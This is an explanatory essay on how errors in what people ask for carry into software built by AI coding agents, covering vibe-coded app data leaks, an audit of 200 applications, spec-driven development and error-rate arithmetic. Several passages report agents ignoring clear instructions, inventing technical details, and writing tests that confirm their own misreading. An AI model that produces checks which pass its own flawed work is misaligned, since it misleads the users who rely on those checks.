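Access control, the rules about who may see or change what, is easy to leave out because its absence doesn't show in normal use. Suppose the shop owner asks an agent for a page that lists members' addresses and purchases. The page appears and everything on it is correct, but the owner would have to open it while logged out to discover that strangers can see it too.

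According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security company Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible items containing sensitive company data among 380,000 that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. One app for a hospital held summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Another contained conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Axios itself confirmed several other cases, including one that showed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

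On some of these services, apps were public by default, so people who said nothing about access left their apps open to anyone without knowing it. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doubts she will think about access rules.

The companies dispute part of this account. Replit's chief executive said that public apps are supposed to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that two of the apps' owners had made them public on purpose. But PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* reports that Red Access contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. Axios describes exposed data but no cases of misuse, so we don't know what harm followed.

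*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, November 2026) reported that researchers had examined 159,041 Lovable apps and found about 4,000 (2.5%) leaking private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen* (Dobler, 2026) gives a larger number, 7,403 sites from which anyone could retrieve email addresses without logging in.

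People also disagree about who should have stated the missing requirement. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in sites built with Lovable. Their databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that decide which records each visitor may read or change. According to the entry, Lovable rejects the blame because customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. A customer who has never heard of row-level security can hardly ask for it, though the same division of work would be reasonable between a database company and a programmer.

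The same rules were missing from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers gained access to the whole database within minutes. It held private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys that would have let an attacker take over the agents' accounts. The founder had said publicly that he didn't write any of the code, but also that he had a vision for the technical architecture, so he may have known how to program.

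Moltbook's team made its first repair within an hour and a half of Wiz's report and needed three more over the next hour and a half. The early repairs stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit other people's posts. "Keep the data private" involved several requirements, and the team met them one at a time as Wiz pointed them out.

### An audit of 200 applications

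Incidents don't show how common the problem is. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 web applications, chosen at random from 984 that were online and had public code. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. They ran four AI-based security audits on every application, and two of the researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand.

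Deng and colleagues found 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the applications and faulty access control in 64%. These shares are far higher than the 2.5% of Lovable apps that leaked private data, partly because Deng and colleagues examined the code in depth and counted any weakness that an attacker could exploit. They didn't audit similar applications written by people, so the figures don't show that AI made the applications less secure. The researchers also don't report how many of the builders could program.

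One application had a login page that never checked the password. The code contained a note to add the check later, but nobody did. The page would have seemed to work for anyone who tested it with the right password. FlowCheck would help little with flaws like these. About three-quarters of the access control faults were in code that runs on the server, where users can't see it.

Deng and colleagues attribute 63.4% of the flaws to gaps in knowledge, where the user and the agent may both have failed to recognise what security required. The figure does not show how many flaws came from users' omissions, because it includes cases where the agent relied on technical details it had invented, and because the researchers worked from the code, its history and its comments, not from the users' conversations with the agent. Other flaws were clearly the agent's fault. In one application, it added a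 security check to a new feature but left 11 older functions unprotected.

The researchers traced only nine flaws to an instruction that was itself unsafe, but they could identify such flaws only when the instruction remained in the project's files. In one project, the instruction was to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places. The agent followed it and published a key that almost anyone could decode.

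Deng and colleagues tested several ways to reduce the flaws. Two of the most effective were a prompt that asked for software ready for real use and an agent set up with extra security measures, though neither removed the flaws entirely. The security measures have an advantage for non-programmers because the agent's provider can add them without the user asking.

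## Whether the older findings carry over to people directing AI

Engineers at JPL and Bosch wrote requirements for other people to interpret, while spreadsheet authors wrote formulas that a computer followed exactly. A coding agent can turn a loose description into working software within minutes. A flaw in the description may do more harm than before because no developer is there to question it, or less harm because making a new version takes so little time.

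### Proposals to state intent and leave the code to machines

Several groups want people to specify software in words and hardly touch the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* presents Spec Kit, a toolkit for doing this. A developer describes what to build and why, and a coding agent expands the description into a detailed specification. The developer then adds technical constraints, and the agent writes a plan, divides it into small tasks and carries them out. GitHub expects the developer to check the result of each stage before the next one begins. It describes the approach as a move from code to intent as "the source of truth".

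*Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a stricter version, "spec-as-source", in which people edit only the specification and a machine regenerates the code after every change. The paper claims that this keeps the specification and the code always in agreement. Engineers already work this way in some fields, for example when they generate control software from diagrams called Simulink models. But each part of a Simulink model has an exact meaning, whereas an agent could turn "20% off for members" into either of two different programs that both match the sentence.

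If people edit only the specification, it makes sense for them to review only the specification too. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this, because an agent can always regenerate the code. The paper acknowledges that an error in the specification will reach every program generated from it.

The AI company Conjecture has a different plan, which is to build "cognitive software". *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes this as instructions that you could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to follow, but that nobody can yet write as ordinary code. Miller's students wrote instructions of this kind for an imaginary clerk and often left out steps.

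Leahy and Alfour don't want to rely on everyday English alone, and they regard programming language design as the field that has studied how to tell a computer what you want and get it. They are therefore developing CTAC, a language that mixes ordinary code with requests to an AI model. In one of their examples, a line of code sends a model the request "a random fluffy mammal" and stores the answer under a name the rest of the program can use.

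Conjecture makes strong claims about control. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aimed to build "predictably boundable systems", and *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* promises an approach that "keeps humans in the driver's seat the whole way". Conjecture proposes assembling large systems from small programs that people can read. Someone can then review a program before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study a record of what it did.

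One inspiration was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them in harder tasks. Leahy and Alfour admit that Voyager's collection of programs became messy, with entries such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", and consider this a key problem to solve.

People can check readable programs in ways they can't check the billions of numbers inside an AI model. But spreadsheets are readable too, and seeing the formulas didn't help people find more errors in the experiment by Galletta and others. Readability helps even less when the error is a missing rule. The roadmap includes no test of whether people state their wishes more accurately in CTAC, which was still an early proof of concept in 2024.

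In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public projects, though a single app generator had created 13,749 of these. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made tools for specification-first development, and analysed Reddit discussions.

Most of the practitioners who used the tools rather than made them read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. In a sample of 266 active projects, bots had written 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines of a specification, though people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere. A developer who approves a specification without reading it has little control over what the agent builds.

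Most participants also said that code and specification diverged. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a 60-minute logout limit when the specification requires 30 minutes. Many participants found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took about twice as long and they couldn't prove it had improved the code. All the interviewees had at least a year of software development experience, so non-programmers might get different results.

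### The case that errors move into the statement

In the late 1970s, long before programming in everyday language was practical, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to it in a note titled *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He questioned the assumption that people would have less to do if machines understood their language, and argued that a change in how people and machines communicate can create more work for both.

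Dijkstra argued mainly that mistakes are harder to detect in everyday language than in formal text. A formal text has to follow a few simple rules, so a computer can reject many silly mistakes with an error message instead of producing a wrong answer. In everyday language, he wrote, it is easy to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

He also suspected that such machines would be as hard to use as to build. The trip planner that an AI built for a primary-school teacher is evidence against this, although testing it took far longer than building it. Formal notation also prevents fewer errors than he suggested in his note. People trained in temporal logic still wrote formulas that were legal but wrong.

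A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on the notation. Somebody has to decide what members pay for a jacket that is already on sale. A programmer writing the discount by hand may notice the question and ask the owner, but an agent may settle it without telling anyone. GitHub concedes that a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" forces a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and developers often don't find out which until they are deep into the work.

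Research on human error also suggests that a new tool won't make people much more accurate. Panko reports that people make errors in about 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial mental actions, with similar rates for writing, calculating and programming. If these errors come from the way people think, they should also appear when people write requests to an AI.

Handing everything to one agent can also remove a safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. An agent that takes "members" to mean everyone with an account will give all of them the discount, then write a test that confirms they get it.

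### The case that AI makes early errors matter less

Defenders of programming by stated intent can reply that most of the older studies involved machines with no common sense. Dijkstra himself called the computer a "faithful slave" that would carry out nonsensical instructions. A home automation service never suggests a second rule to turn the heating off, but an AI model can add one because it has learned how people normally use heating. The trip planner also had useful features that the teacher hadn't requested.

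Stating intent can also prevent errors instead of moving them. With AutoTap, people who stated what should always or never be true got some tasks right far more often than people who wrote the rules themselves.

An AI can also ask about what is missing, which helped a great deal in the tests based on freelance software jobs. But nearly all the models in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) asked fewer questions than the programming tasks required. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, though many of its questions didn't address the main ambiguities.

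*Asking but Missing* (2026) examines the same weakness in requests for data, in cases where a model writes the program before anyone has identified the decision that determines the result. Asking more questions may not solve this. On the ambiguous tasks that Richter and Papadakis tested, the first round of questions raised the share of correct programs by 10.4 percentage points, and further rounds added only 4.5 points.

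Quick trial versions may be a bigger advantage. At Bosch, requirement defects took longer to repair the later the team found them. GitHub says that changing course with an agent means updating the specification, regenerating the plan and letting the agent do the rest. The shop owner doesn't have to think of sale items in advance if they can ring up a few purchases, see a total they don't like and ask for a change.

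In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a few practitioners built a prototype when they had only a vague idea, and others read an agent's draft and discovered what they hadn't yet decided. The spacecraft studies showed that even experts can't state every requirement at the start, but people who can easily revise their software don't need to.

Revision fixes only the errors that somebody notices in time. The owner will probably see a wrong price within a week, but may never notice that strangers can open the list of members, and a new version won't undo a leak. Revisions can also break things that used to work, as happened in the applications built for the FlowCheck study. Easy revision should therefore help most with everyday behaviour that users can see and reverse, and least with security and rare events.

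### Four predictions from the older evidence

If the older findings carry over, they lead to predictions that researchers could test on people who direct AI:

| Prediction | Basis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions will outnumber slips | Omissions made up 31% and 53% of errors in two spreadsheet experiments, and mechanical errors 23% and 3% | Requests contain more mistyped values than missing rules |
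| People will miss omissions when checking | Spreadsheet checkers find about half of wrong formulas but few omissions | People notice missing rules as often as wrong ones |
| Confidence will exceed accuracy | Students put their chance of an error at 18%, but 86% had made one | People's estimates match their actual error rates |
| Long tasks will accumulate errors | Small risks compound over many linked cells | The share of faulty programs stays level as tasks grow |

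Omissions were common in a study of queries to AI that researchers reworded after seeing an agent's answer. But the study didn't count slips, so its data can't establish whether omissions or slips are more frequent. Omissions may also do more damage than vague wording, since the agents that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the restrictions.

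The evidence on checking fits the prediction better. The business professionals Virk and Liu studied overlooked missing elements more often than explicit mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) found that experts can miss hidden flaws too. In that study, 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

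The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants needed a substitute measure. In 11 of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, the substitute came from the same variables that the model used to predict it. The model could therefore score well without predicting anything about who would leave. None of these 11 participants noticed, including four with expertise in data science. This shows how easily people accept a result that looks complete, although participants had little time and the flaw was not something left out of a request.

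In the same study, participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Confidence therefore did not reliably indicate quality, though Ma and colleagues didn't measure whether participants were overconfident overall. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources with first-hand accounts, also reports uncritical trust and skipped testing. But non-developers in Fawzy and colleagues' survey tended to agree that AI-written code is often fragile. People may believe this in general and still expect their own program to work.

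The prediction about long tasks has the least direct support. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study said that specifications and code eventually grew too large for people to review. But none of these studies gave similar people tasks of different lengths and compared the results. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per message fell over time, so people can probably attempt longer tasks now before errors become likely.

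The older evidence doesn't predict one common problem with AI agents, their failure to follow clear instructions, because a spreadsheet calculates whatever formula the user enters. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, this failure caused more than twice as many breakdowns as underspecified instructions did.

### A worked illustration

As an illustration, not a forecast, the following calculation applies the spreadsheet error rates to someone who makes 25 linked decisions, all of which must be right for the result to be right.

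Panko's average error rate is 3.9%. Suppose an AI prevents every mechanical error, which made up 23% of the errors in one of his experiments. That leaves 3.9% × 0.77, or about 3.0%. People who check spreadsheets find 60% of the errors on average. If people find and correct the same share of the remaining errors, the rate falls to about 1.2%.

| Stage | Error rate per decision | Chance of at least one error in 25 decisions |
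|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3.9% | 63% |
| AI prevents mechanical errors | 3.0% | 53% |
| Checking finds 60% of the rest | 1.2% | 26% |

Preventing nearly a quarter of the errors lowers the chance of a wrong result by only ten percentage points, because a single error of any other kind still makes the result wrong. If only 3% of errors were mechanical, as in the experiment with the wall problem, preventing them would lower the chance only to 62%.

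Checking has a larger effect, but the calculation assumes that people find every kind of error equally well. If they found 60% of the logic errors and none of the omissions, the final figure would be about 38% instead of 26%. Longer tasks also increase the risk. Even at 1.2% per decision, 100 linked decisions would have a 70% chance of containing at least one error.

These numbers can't predict how often people will get faulty software from an AI. Researchers can count spreadsheet cells and check each against its one correct content, but they can't do this with a request. "20% off for members" settles one decision and leaves an unknown number open, so nobody can say whether the owner's request involves five decisions or 50. Participants in the spreadsheet experiments also had written instructions, while the owner has to think of everything unprompted.

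Errors aren't independent either. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some projects may be harder, or some developers may be quicker to complain. In either case, the formula would overstate the share of programs with an error, as it does for spreadsheets.

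The AI's effect is the hardest part to estimate. It can't prevent every slip, because the owner may still type 20 instead of 25 in the request. But it may correct faulty logic, and the calculation assumes it corrects none. If it corrected all the logic and mechanical errors, leaving only omissions, the chance of an error would be about 26% before anyone checked. It could also fill in some of the omissions, which could bring the figure well below 26%. But an agent that ignores instructions or invents a flawed measure adds errors of its own, which could push the figure above 63%.
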